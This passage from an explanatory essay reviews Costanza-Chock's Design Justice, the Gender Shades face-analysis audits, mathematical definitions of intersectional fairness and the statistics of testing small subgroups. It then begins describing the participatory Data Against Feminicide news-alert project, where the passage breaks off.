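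| What the work is for | Use design to sustain, heal and empower communities, and to seek liberation from oppressive systems (1). Put the effect on the community above the designer's intentions (3). Work towards solutions that exploit nobody and reconnect people to the earth and each other (9). |

More than 300 people and organisations had signed up to the principles by the time of the book. Signing demands little of them, because most of the principles are hard to fail. A company that holds one focus group could claim to have centred people's voices. The eighth principle, community control of the result, is the most demanding because the community could then change the result or shut it down.

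### Designing for the average user

Designers call the actions that an object makes possible its affordances. A chair, for example, affords sitting. Costanza-Chock complains that Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things*, a standard textbook, treats affordances as nearly the same for everyone. The book covers left-handed, old, disabled and foreign people in three pages called "Designing for Special People".

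An affordance can fail because people don't perceive it. A picture of a floppy disk means "save" only to people who have learned what it stands for. People can also perceive an affordance they can't use, as a wheelchair user does at the foot of a staircase. The philosopher D. E. Wittkower uses the term "dysaffordance" for cases where people have to misdescribe themselves to use something. Costanza-Chock meets one whenever an airline's booking form offers only "male" and "female".

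The stakes can be much higher than with a booking form. A spirometer measures how much air a person's lungs can hold. Early lung doctors believed that capacity varied by race, so manufacturers added a "race correction" button. Costanza-Chock cites the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's account of 15,000 asbestos workers who sued their employer in 1999. Because of the correction, Black workers had to show worse lung function than white workers to qualify for compensation. The spirometer, like the scanner with its two body models, caused harm by treating groups differently. Designs can also cause harm by ignoring differences between groups, and Costanza-Chock's main example is the A/B test.

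In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to random sets of users and keeps the version that does better on average. Suppose a new page saves 90 per cent of users two seconds each and slows the other 10 per cent down by ten seconds each. The average saving is (0.9 × 2) − (0.1 × 10) = 0.8 seconds, so the company keeps the new page even though one user in ten is worse off.

The damage can also build up. Suppose half of the minority who lost out stop using the site. The minority now makes up five in every 95 users, or about 5.3 per cent. The company then tests another change, which again saves the majority two seconds but delays the minority by thirty. Before anyone left, this change would have failed, with an average loss of 1.2 seconds. Now it passes, with an average gain of about 0.3 seconds, because the people who left are no longer counted.

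Costanza-Chock describes this kind of spiral for websites in the United States, where about 41 million people speak Spanish at home. A site that opens in English will lose some of them. Its later tests then include fewer Spanish speakers and are more likely to favour English menus. The mechanism is convincing, but Costanza-Chock supports it with hypothetical cases and gives no measurement of how large the effect usually is.

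As a remedy, Design Justice proposes looking at the results for different groups separately. If the results conflict, the designers should decide openly whom to favour. Costanza-Chock accepts that any design will favour some users, but objects to doing so without admitting it. One difficulty is that separating the results requires the company to know its users' race, gender or disability, which raises the paradox of exposure.

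A/B tests also serve the goals of whoever chooses the measure of success. A company that wants more personal information from its users can test which page gets them to share the most. The test would still serve the company's goal even if the company reported the results separately for each group.

### Personas and other stand-ins

User-centred design is supposed to prevent such problems by studying the people who will use a product and testing it on them throughout. *Design Practices* (Costanza-Chock, 2020), the book's second chapter, points out that this is circular because the users a company can easily study are the ones its existing products already suit. When designers have to imagine other users, they tend to imagine people like themselves. Costanza-Chock cites research in which even diverse teams pictured a user from the dominant group unless someone specified otherwise.

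Costanza-Chock also gives a commercial reason, drawing on the work of Eric von Hippel, a management professor at MIT. It's cheaper to make one product for many people than several products for a few people each, so even a team that perfectly represented its users would be under pressure to design for the largest or richest group. In 2016 the dating app Tinder started letting people describe themselves as nonbinary or trans, but it still matched everyone as either a man or a woman.

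Many design teams use personas, which are short descriptions of invented users, usually with a name and a picture, to keep other people in mind. Some evidence suggests that personas help designers stay focused on the intended use, and Costanza-Chock accepts that they can be worthwhile if they come from careful research or if community members write them. But designers often make them up without research or community input, and one website generates them at random. A persona based on a stereotype can be worse than none, because the team then believes it has considered the group's needs.

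Costanza-Chock found no systematic study of whether diverse personas lead to less discriminatory designs, and no study that compared using invented personas with having the kinds of users they describe on the design team. So the claim that personas are a poor substitute for people is plausible but untested.

The evidence against disability simulation is stronger. In these exercises, a non-disabled designer might spend time in a wheelchair to find out what it's like. Costanza-Chock cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, as having discredited the practice. The designer learns what it's like to be new to a wheelchair, without the skills of experienced users, and so overestimates what those users can't do. The designer may then think of gadgets to help people walk, when wheelchair users might rather have a ramp.

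### Accountability and ownership

Co-design brings in real people instead, but Costanza-Chock thinks this can still go wrong. A company can run a workshop, collect ideas from the participants and sell them the resulting product, while the designers get the patents and the credit. This can happen even if nobody lies to the participants and they enjoy the workshop.

Many projects also involve people too late. Costanza-Chock suggests drawing a graph with the stages of a project along the bottom and the rungs of Arnstein's ladder up the side. The line for a typical project might rise when the team is gathering ideas, drop while it builds the product and rise again for testing. If people have little say when the team defines the problem, later participation can't make up for it. For example, a landlord may ask tenants to test a new app for reporting repairs when they would have preferred more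 repair staff.

Design justice asks for accountability and ownership as well as inclusion. Accountability means that the people most affected lead the process, or at least that the designers formally answer to them. Ownership means that the community owns the process and its results. This could involve a governing council with real powers, or a written agreement on who makes decisions, who owns the product and how to share profits and credit.

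Some of the evidence comes from a project that Costanza-Chock helped to lead, which included interviews with 109 people who work on technology for social causes and focus groups with 79. One funder had paid for a tool to help poor workers claim a tax credit. The English version got plenty of use, but hardly anyone used the Spanish and Vietnamese versions. In another case, a team's iPad self-assessment for elderly people failed completely, and a brochure did much better.

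Nearly all the interviewees said that affected people should be involved throughout. Their testimony is useful, but most of them already cared about social justice, and they were describing failures from memory. Their stories show that designers often misjudge what people want, but not that community ownership would have prevented the failures, since more user research might have been enough. The funder of the tax tool admitted not knowing why it had failed.

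The case for ownership seems to rest more on fairness: people who contribute the ideas should share in the proceeds, and people who live with a system should be able to change it.

Ownership also means paying for repairs and security updates, and practitioners in the same study complained that funders prefer new projects to maintaining old ones. A tenants' group has little control over an app it owns if it can't afford a programmer.

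### Refusing to build

The people affected by a system sometimes want no system at all rather than a better version. *Design Justice* treats refusal as a legitimate result of a design process. Its main example is #TechWontBuildIt, a hashtag that technology workers used to object to military, police and immigration contracts.

Costanza-Chock applies the idea to software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Many researchers want to make its errors fairer. Costanza-Chock, who wants to abolish prisons, would rather not spend money on improving a tool that helps to run them, and would reduce detention before trial and eventually end it. But judges will go on detaining people in the meantime, and a defendant whose hearing is tomorrow might be better off with the fairer tool. Architects have had a similar argument over immigration detention centres. Some want to improve conditions through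 redesign, and others want to boycott the work.

Refusing a technology may also fail to stop the activity it was meant to automate. In 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security wanted software that would use social media to predict which immigrants were desirable. After protests from civil liberties and immigrant groups, it said that such software was not yet possible. It then planned to spend over $100 million on 180 people to monitor immigrants' social media by hand. The protests stopped the algorithm and perhaps limited the scale of the monitoring, but they did not end the policy.

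Refusal is also in some tension with the principle that designers should be facilitators, because an engineer who refuses on behalf of strangers to build something has made the decision for them. This is less of a problem when engineers act alongside the people affected. During the campaign against Salesforce's contract with the US border agency, the Texas immigrant rights group RAICES turned down $250,000 from the company.

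Costanza-Chock gives no general test for when to repair a system and when to refuse it. For example, a gender-neutral model removes the fault that the book describes in the airport scanner, but someone who thinks airport screening is mostly for show would still object to the searches.

### How the book differs from Data Feminism

The two books have a lot in common and aren't independent, since D'Ignazio read early drafts of *Design Justice*. They differ most clearly in what they examine. D'Ignazio and Klein would ask who supplied the body measurements behind the scanner's models and why the data had only two categories. Costanza-Chock asks about these things too, along with the button, the search rule and the officer's training. This wider view is useful because, with only better data, officers still wouldn't have known who should search a nonbinary traveller.

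They also differ over the remedy, though only in emphasis. Data Feminism mostly advises people who work with data on how to work differently, and presents community leadership and ownership as an ideal. Costanza-Chock treats community control as central, and holds that a designer who does everything else well still falls short without it.

Costanza-Chock distrusts companies more than D'Ignazio and Klein did in 2020, and counts capitalism itself among the systems that design should help to dismantle. *Design Practices* cites a McKinsey study of 366 firms, in which US companies with more racially diverse executives tended to have higher profits. Costanza-Chock regards diversity as worthwhile but thinks the business case for it does not address structural inequality. Costanza-Chock also prefers other kinds of organisation, and co-founded a worker-owned cooperative. But a reader inside a large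 company will find the book's advice on testing easier to use than its advice on ownership.

### Who speaks for a community?

If a community is to lead a project, someone has to represent it. To address this problem, Costanza-Chock argues that designers should work with existing community organisations that marginalized people lead and can hold to account. In a project on gentrification, for instance, designers might interview landlords, officials and wealthy newcomers, but would work under organisations that represent the residents facing displacement.

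Working with an organisation is better than picking a few individuals for a workshop, because others can check its history and its members can complain if it misrepresents them. But the designers still choose the organisation, and some of the worst-affected people don't belong to any. Representation was easier for the Scandinavian unions, which had defined memberships and already bargained on their members' behalf. No equivalent body represents everyone whom an airport scanner wrongly flags.

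GAO's review suggests that a project can partly protect itself against out-of-touch representatives by also using a survey or complaint records. The seven organisations in the review could say which groups had trouble at checkpoints, but only data on ordinary passengers could show how often.

Communities also disagree among themselves. For example, some residents may want cameras in their building because of burglaries, while others fear that the police will use the footage against them. Both groups live with the results and can appeal to lived experience, so the principle of centring affected people doesn't settle the matter. The residents need a procedure, such as a vote with protection for the minority, and the principles don't include one. Costanza-Chock reasonably says that how a community decides what it wants is a question for democratic theory, but a project team has to act before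 that question is answered.

### Expertise and competing claims

The principles call everyone an expert and the designer a facilitator, but Costanza-Chock maintains that technical skill still matters. A team can give the drawing to its best illustrator, and it doesn't have to vote on everything. In reply to the complaint that committees produce mediocre work, *Design Justice* points out that the internet came out of community consensus. That community consisted largely of engineers, though, which weakens the example.

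A better defence of the principles separates the kinds of knowledge involved. A trans traveller knows what the alarm leads to and how it feels, but doesn't learn from going through the scanner how many weapons a new algorithm would miss. In one failure described in Costanza-Chock's own interviews, a team built a system for registering voters by text message, then added a way to vote, without considering that text messages aren't encrypted and that phone companies could hand over the records. Community members could have explained why exposure would be dangerous, but it took technical knowledge to see that the system would expose them.

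Costanza-Chock also claims that community members are sure to have ideas that outsiders would be very unlikely to think of. Von Hippel's research gives this some support, because he found that users come up with many innovations. But his innovators are often the most skilled users in fields such as extreme sports. They have the means to act on their unusual needs, while many marginalized people have such needs but lack the means.

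The hardest objection to answer is that the principles can't be used to rank competing claims. Costanza-Chock does give one rule, to favour designs that shift advantages towards people who are disadvantaged. This works when one side is clearly better off, but not when a kerb that guides blind pedestrians gets in the way of wheelchair users. The rule also doesn't set how large a loss to the majority is acceptable for a small gain to a minority.

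Costanza-Chock's own judgements are more flexible than the principles suggest. The book describes a small house in Uruguay with a sleeping loft at the top of a steep ladder. Many disabled and elderly people couldn't get up there, but Costanza-Chock likes the loft and would keep it. Costanza-Chock judges the front door differently, because its narrow width and raised lip make it hard to get a wheelchair into the house at all. The implied rule seems to be that shutting people out of an extra is more acceptable than shutting them out of the whole thing. This rule is sensible and more useful to a designer than several of the ten principles, but people can still disagree about what counts as an extra.

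The principles can also conflict. Costanza-Chock admits that an inclusive process can produce something nobody needs, and that a closed one can produce something people love. In that case, principle 3 would favour the closed process and principle 8 the inclusive one. Costanza-Chock doesn't think this tension can be fully resolved. How much it matters depends on how often designers working alone get things right for people unlike themselves.

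## What does intersectional analysis demand of a dataset or a model test?

A developer who wants to know whether a model works for Black women needs test data that includes enough Black women, and has to report their results separately. Face analysis in the mid-2010s fell short on both counts. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) checked two standard sets of face photographs. One, a US government set of 500 public figures, included only 22 darker-skinned women (4.4 per cent). A program could have got all 22 wrong and still scored 95.6 per cent overall.

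### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa supplied mostly darker-skinned faces, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden mostly lighter-skinned ones. All six parliaments had an unusually large number of women. A dermatologist classified each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types, and the researchers counted the first three as lighter and the rest as darker. They used skin type rather than race because people who count as Black in the United States vary widely in skin colour, and because racial categories differ between countries.

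In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as a man's or a woman's. None of the companies documented its program's accuracy on existing tests. The table gives the percentage of each group that each program mislabelled.

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
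| Women | 567 | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Darker-skinned people | 589 | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

(The paper defines its error rate slightly differently, as one minus the positive predictive value. But the figures only add up as shares of each group: for Microsoft, 56 + 19 + 5 + 0 = 80 mistakes, or 6.3 per cent of 1,270.)

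A test by gender alone or skin type alone would have revealed a problem here, but would have been misleading about whom it affected. Face++ misclassified 16.5 per cent of darker-skinned people and 4.7 per cent of lighter-skinned people. A developer who saw only those two numbers might have collected more photographs of darker-skinned men, the group on which Face++ already did best.

Poor photographs could have explained some of the gap, since the European pictures tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, where the pictures were good and the members of parliament varied in skin type. Microsoft's system made mistakes there only on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 23.8 per cent of them. This makes image quality an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, though the researchers caution that skin colour may not be the direct cause either. Darker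 skin may accompany face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

A reader of *Data Feminism* would spot weaknesses in the test. It uses two gender categories because the programs it tested did, and the researchers assigned people to them based on names, titles and appearance. The Fitzpatrick scale also uses three of its six skin types for people whom others would see as white, and divides everyone else rather coarsely.

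Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit and published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. On the same photographs, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent for Microsoft, from 34.5 to 4.1 per cent for Face++ and from 34.7 to 17.0 per cent for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. The contrast suggests that publicity pushed the three named companies to improve. It's not conclusive, because the first audit has no results for Amazon and Kairos to compare with, and because the named companies knew what kind of photographs to prepare for. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, some companies later pulled back their face recognition systems after bad press about the systems' accuracy for Black women.

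### What newer audits find

Some face analysis systems in use still make far more errors for some groups than for others. In tests made public in December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory examined the face-search software that police use with the Police National Database. It measured how often the software returned a match for someone who wasn't in the database. At one setting, this happened in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. But the overall rate for Black people was far from the rate for either Black men (0.4 per cent) or Black women (9.9 per cent).

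Language models show smaller gaps, and not always in the direction one would guess. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They assigned each applicant's apparent race and gender at random. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but marked Black men down. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. A comparison of Black and white applicants that ignored gender would have averaged the bonus for Black women with the penalty for Black men, and so understated both.

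All five of those models are now out of date, and developers can retrain a model in ways that reverse such a pattern. The study is therefore a good reason to test current models by subgroup, but its results don't reliably predict how those models will perform.

### Why testing one characteristic at a time fails

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a clear example of how a system can pass separate tests for gender and race but still fail a group defined by both. Suppose 400 people apply for a loan: 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women. The system accepts only the Black men and the white women. It has accepted half of each gender and half of each racial group, so it passes both tests, yet it has rejected every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of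 drawing electoral districts to get a chosen result.

Milder versions of that system can arise by accident. If a developer adjusts a model until it accepts women as often as men, all the additional women it accepts could be white. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for removing bias often passed single-axis tests but still failed people at the intersections.

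Testing combinations of characteristics also covers each characteristic on its own, at least for outcomes such as acceptance. The acceptance rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women, white women and so on, so it must lie within the range of those rates. If the rates for all the combinations are close together, the rates for women and men must be close too. The loan example shows that the rates for women and men can be close even when the rates for the combinations are not.

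### The arithmetic of small groups

Testing combinations is difficult because the number of subgroups grows quickly. A developer who wants results for every combination of three genders, six ethnic groups, four age bands and two disability statuses has 3 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 144 subgroups to test. Even if a test set of 10,000 people were divided evenly, each subgroup would have only about 69.

For an error rate p measured on n people, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). An error rate of 10 per cent measured on 69 people has a margin of about 7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 per cent. To reduce the margin to 2 points, the developer needs about 860 people in each subgroup, or roughly 124,000 in all.

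Subgroups in real samples also vary in size. If one person in a thousand belongs to a subgroup, a random sample has to include about 860,000 people to reach 860 of them. It's much cheaper to recruit from small groups deliberately, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they chose their countries. They could manage with 1,270 photographs because they compared only four groups and the gaps in error rates were huge. Even so, some of their results for smaller subsets are weak evidence. IBM's program made no mistakes on lighter-skinned South African women, but there were only 27 of them, and a program with a true error rate of 10 per cent would get all 27 right about one time in seventeen.

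In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 subgroups in a plausible European audit, even without age. A test set of 10,000 people would have about four in each subgroup on average. They point out that the problem is in some ways worse in Europe than in America, because discrimination in Europe often affects small groups within small groups, such as Roma people in Hungary's housing market.

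Many audits ignore this and compare each group's result with a fixed limit. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that this produces false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. Suppose the true error rate is 10 per cent for each of the 144 subgroups, so there are no real gaps, and the auditor flags any group with a measured rate of 15 per cent or more. With 69 people in each group, about a dozen groups will exceed the limit by chance. But a group of 3,000 people with a measured rate of 14 per cent will pass, although its four-point gap is almost certainly real.

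In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), Ferrara proposes choosing the method according to the size of the group. Large groups get an ordinary significance test. For small groups, the auditor uses a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of plausible rates and narrows it as results come in. Ferrara also works out the smallest gap that an audit could detect in a group of a given size. For any smaller gap, the auditor should report "don't know". This is better than a false alarm, but members of a small group may well get "don't know" every time.

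Audits of language models can avoid part of the problem, because the auditor can write as many test cases as necessary. An and colleagues, for example, didn't need to collect CVs from thousands of Black men. But such a test shows only how a model reacts to a signal of race or gender, such as a name. A developer needs data from actual people to find out whether speech recognition works for older Black women, or whether a medical model misses their illnesses.

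### Two definitions of intersectional fairness

Researchers have tried to write intersectional fairness down as a formula, and the two best-known attempts treat small groups in opposite ways.

Kearns and colleagues call their test subgroup fairness. For each group, they take its share of the population, α, and the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, β. A system passes if α × β is no greater than some limit γ for every group. The same formula works for false-alarm rates. A 30-point gap for 1 per cent of people and a 1-point gap for 30 per cent of people both give α × β = 0.003, so they count as equally bad.

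Weighting by group size makes some sense. In a population of 100,000, each of those gaps means that about 300 people miss out. Kearns and colleagues also use the weighting because nobody can reliably measure a rate for a tiny group. But most people would think it worse for a group of 1,000 to lose 300 acceptances than for a group of 30,000 to do so. Himmelreich and colleagues add that a limit of 0.01 gives no protection to a group that makes up less than 1 per cent of the population, because the system could reject every member and accept everybody else.

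They also argue that the formula discourages developers from collecting data. If a group makes up 1 per cent of a dataset and has a 70-point gap, it scores 0.007. If the developer recruits more members until they make up 20 per cent, the same gap scores 0.14, so the system looks twenty times worse. This objection seems weaker than the first, because the formula is about shares of the population, and an auditor can weight an enlarged sample back to those shares.

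To test for subgroup fairness without checking every combination of characteristics, an auditor can train a second program to predict the system's decisions from people's protected characteristics alone. If this program does clearly better than guessing, the rule it has learned picks out a group that the system treats differently. In the loan example, the rule would be "accept people who are Black or women, but not both". Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast method is guaranteed to find such a group in every case. Ordinary learning methods often work in practice, however, and the researchers used one to train a system with roughly equal false-alarm rates across groups defined by combinations of up to 18 characteristics.

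Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that subgroup fairness gives the least weight to the minorities whom intersectionality is supposed to protect. Their alternative, differential fairness, ignores the size of the group. It compares the probability of each outcome in every pair of subgroups, and requires that

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | subgroup A) / P(outcome | subgroup B) ≤ e^ε.

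If all the probabilities are equal, ε is 0. The idea comes from a guideline in US employment law, under which a success rate for one group that is less than 80 per cent of another's counts as evidence of discrimination. That ratio corresponds to an ε of about 0.22.

Foulds and colleagues illustrate the measure with an invented university that admits applicants of two genders and two races. The largest ratios are between rejection rates. They are about 1.3 between genders, about 2.4 between races, and about 4.5 between subgroups defined by both, because the university rejects 25 of 80 applicants in one subgroup and only 6 of 87 in another.

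Using ratios also has drawbacks. If a lender accepts 60 per cent of one subgroup and 30 per cent of another, ε is about 0.69. It is the same if the lender accepts 99 per cent of one and 98 per cent of the other, because the second subgroup then has twice the rejection rate. ε also depends on the most extreme pair, so a few people in a very small subgroup can determine it. If a subgroup has five members and the system accepts none of them, the raw ratio is infinite. Foulds and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a small constant to the counts.

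They also trained a model to predict income from US census data while keeping ε low. With the 80 per cent rule as the target, accuracy fell only from 83.9 to 82.3 per cent. The largest ratio between subgroups fell from about 5 to about 1.5 in the model's predicted probabilities, but only from about 8 to about 5 in its actual yes-or-no decisions. The second result matters more because people have to live with the decisions.

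Both definitions require equality, which a system can achieve by treating everybody badly. A lender that rejects all applicants satisfies both perfectly. Himmelreich and colleagues propose a minimum standard instead, such as 85 per cent accuracy for every group. The auditor must then decide what to assume when the evidence is limited. An "optimist" presumes that a system is fair unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum, while a "pessimist" presumes that it's unfair until the data show that every group meets it.

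For a subgroup of 69 people with a measured accuracy of 90 per cent, the formula puts the true figure between about 84 and 96 per cent. This group would pass under the optimistic rule but not under the pessimistic one. The optimistic rule would even pass a group of that size with a measured accuracy of 80 per cent. Tommie Moore lost her case against Hughes Helicopters under roughly this rule, since the small numbers counted against her rather than the company. The rule also gives developers a reason to avoid collecting more data, though the temptation may be smaller in practice, because both scores tended to rise as researchers added data in experiments on 18 datasets.

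The pessimist's rule seems right for systems that can do serious harm, but the simple formula for the margin of error fails for the smallest groups. If a system gets all five members of a group right, the formula gives a margin of zero, and even the pessimist would certify the system as perfect for them. Ferrara's Bayesian method would handle this case better, and Himmelreich and colleagues offer their own metrics only as illustrations.

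### Missing demographic data

A developer can't use any of these formulas without knowing which subgroup people belong to. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations whose work involved algorithmic fairness or the rules on demographic data. Almost all called access to demographic data a significant barrier. Nearly every company that collected its own data had users' age and gender, but few outside employment, healthcare and some financial services had their race. A product manager at a social media company said, "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'"

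Most of the interviewees worked in the United States, but European law still shaped what they could do. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, puts race, health and sexual orientation in a "special category" that organisations may use only under particular conditions, such as explicit consent. Gender and age aren't in that category. A cautious company that keeps only those two can test the 12 combinations of gender and age in the earlier example, but can't test any of the 144 full subgroups. Legal caution may therefore explain single-axis testing as much as developers' lack of interest does.

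The interviewees said that companies rarely got round this by guessing people's race from names or photographs, partly because users can ask to see the data a company holds on them and might find out what it had guessed. Companies that sell software to other businesses had even less data to work with, as did outside auditors. The interviewees came partly from the researchers' own contacts, so the study can't show how common each obstacle is, but it does show that people whose job is to look for bias often lack the data to do it.

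Under an exception in the EU's 2024 AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, may use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, avoid sharing it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the exception to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that deploy them.

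The exception removes a legal obstacle, but people still have to tell a company that they are disabled or gay, and the paradox of exposure gives some of them good reason to refuse. Andrus and colleagues ask who should decide when collecting this data is justified, and what a company should do about bias when it isn't, rather than concluding that companies should simply collect more.

### Does subgroup testing leave out power?

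Some scholars think this work on subgroups misses the point of intersectionality. In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 AI fairness papers on intersectionality, looking for six themes that Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge regard as central to it. They found that 97 per cent of the papers touched on complexity, usually by considering several characteristics at once, but only 53 per cent discussed power. That share was 64 per cent among papers that cited writing on intersectionality and 25 per cent among the rest.

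A paper needed to address only one of several questions on a theme to count. Only 7 per cent addressed three or more questions about how different social structures relate to one another. However, 30 papers is a small sample, and a single reader may have judged many of them. The broad finding is still believable, because the formulas above contain nothing about power.

Ovalle and colleagues find it ironic that Foulds and colleagues base their measure on a guideline for enforcing Title VII, the law under which, as Crenshaw showed, courts had overlooked Black women. They also criticise related work by Foulds for using the prediction of reoffending as a test problem, because they think a fairer version of that task still supports mass imprisonment. Costanza-Chock makes a similar argument for refusing to build such tools.

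Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that fairness research studies the intersection of attributes, such as race and gender, when it should study the intersection of racism and sexism. Kong takes the face programs as an example. Their training data probably included few Black women, but an intersectional analysis would also examine why. Perhaps the people who collected the images thought of white men as typical human beings, and perhaps the companies employed too few people who would have noticed the omission.

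Kong offers this explanation as a possibility, without direct evidence, and the follow-up audit complicates it. Microsoft and Face++ removed most of the gap within about two years, although racism and sexism persisted. A developer can therefore sometimes fix a disparity without understanding its social causes. But a more accurate program may mainly help the police, as with CloudWalk's program in Zimbabwe. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that US police were more likely to run face searches on African Americans than on other people, which a team that looked only at error rates would have no reason to mention.

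Critics disagree about what counts as intersectional analysis. Ovalle and colleagues describe *Gender Shades* as a study of intersecting subgroups, and object when other researchers cite it as a source on intersectionality. Klein and D'Ignazio say it took an intersectional feminist perspective, though they agree that fairness research as a whole has made weak use of the idea. They want developers to evaluate models before release and to analyse power alongside the results. Mirsch (2025) likewise argues that subgroup formulas can leave out structural inequality, and so proposes ten requirements for designing, assessing and deploying systems.

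### Can intersectionality be a metric?

The *Gender Shades* figures allow a rough numerical check of Crenshaw's point that discrimination against Black women can exceed the sum of its parts. IBM's program misclassified 0.3 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for lighter-skinned women and 11.7 points higher for darker-skinned men. If the two effects added up, the rate for darker-skinned women would have been 18.8 per cent. It was 34.7 per cent, about 16 points higher. The same calculation gives a gap of about 13 points for Microsoft and 29 for Face++.

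However, the result depends on whether the two effects are added or multiplied. Multiplying them gives IBM a predicted error rate of over 280 per cent for darker-skinned women, which is impossible, and the true figure is far lower. The starting figure of 0.3 per cent is also based on a single mistake among 385 men. No statistical rule determines whether to add or multiply. For someone deciding whether to use the program, the actual error rate of 34.7 per cent is more informative than either calculation.

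Every metric also includes a judgement about society. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that differential fairness rests on the assumption that differences between groups mostly come from oppression, so a system should even them out. For people who reject that assumption, they offer a second measure, which subtracts the ε of the existing data from the ε of the system and so counts only the inequality the system adds. They describe this measure as the more politically conservative one. A lender that exactly reproduced fifty years of discrimination would get a perfect score of zero on it. A developer who picks between the two measures takes a position on why groups differ, and can't derive that position from the test data.

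Intersectionality, in the sense Crenshaw and Collins gave the word, can't be a metric. A metric can show that a system fails older Black women, but not why it fails them or whether anyone should be using it. An analysis of power, though, can't detect a 10-point gap in a speech recogniser's performance. Ovalle and colleagues accept this and say they don't reject subgroup fairness outright.

### Which groups should a test include?

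Kong's most practical objection is that subgroup testing has no good stopping point. A developer can keep splitting groups by adding characteristics. *Unfairness in AI* (Blog of the APA, 2022) gives the example of Black women who are also working-class, queer and disabled, and notes that the splitting ends only when each group is one person. If the developer stops earlier, the list of protected groups is arbitrary, which brings back the fairness gerrymandering that the method was meant to prevent.

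Kearns and colleagues have a partial answer. They agree that nobody can demand fairness for every possible group, because the people a system gets wrong are themselves a group, and the system always fails them. They would test only groups that are defined by a reasonably simple rule and are big enough to measure. This stops the splitting for statistical reasons, so how finely a company divides people would depend on how much it spent on data, and the groups left out would tend to be the small ones.

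The formulas of Himmelreich and colleagues cover "all relevant groups", but the user must decide which groups are relevant. A developer who can afford to recruit 860 people from each of only ten of 144 subgroups has to choose which ten to test. Past complaints and known patterns of discrimination are sensible places to start, but people who have learned not to bother complaining leave few records. In 2017 no statistic on the market would have pointed to darker-skinned women, and Buolamwini had a reason to check because a camera had failed to detect her face.

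## What happens when affected communities shape or lead a project?

Several research teams have used Data Feminism or Design Justice to build AI tools with affected communities from the start. One of the best-documented projects, Data Against Feminicide, helps activists find news reports of feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls. D'Ignazio leads it with Isadora Cruxên, Silvana Fumega and Helena Suárez Val, who has recorded feminicides in Uruguay for over ten years.

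Official counts miss many of these killings. Cruxên's *The revolution shall not be automated* reports that a research group in Brazil that works with the project counted at least 1,706 feminicides there in 2023, 16 per cent more than the official statistics.

### Designing a classifier with activists

*Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) reports that the researchers began by interviewing ten monitoring groups for 77 to 115 minutes each. Many of the groups found their cases in online news, which is slow and distressing work. María Salguero, for instance, records over 100 details about each killing on her map of Mexico, and often has to compare several reports because the tabloids get facts wrong. D'Ignazio said in *Do You Want to Use Data to Fight for Justice?*, an interview for Reimagining the Internet, that the activists wanted to meet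 one another and liked the idea of tools that would speed up the work.

Cruxên writes that the project did not set out to build AI. But by August 2020 a project summary, *Feminicide & machine learning* (2020), already gave partly automated detection as the aim. The activists had chosen the problem years earlier, when they started counting feminicides, but the researchers seem to have brought the idea of machine learning.

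Two of the groups became the main design partners. With them, the team settled on a browser extension that highlights names, places, ages and dates in an article, and an email service that looks for new cases. Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, in *News as Data for Activists*, describe how the email service works:

1. Each group chooses its keywords, region and news sources, and the system searches them every day.
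2. A classifier estimates how likely each article is to be relevant, and the system keeps those that score above a threshold, normally 0.75.
3. The system groups articles that seem to describe the same killing. The activists had said that reading many accounts of one death was exhausting.
4. The group gets an email with the results, and its members decide which cases to record.

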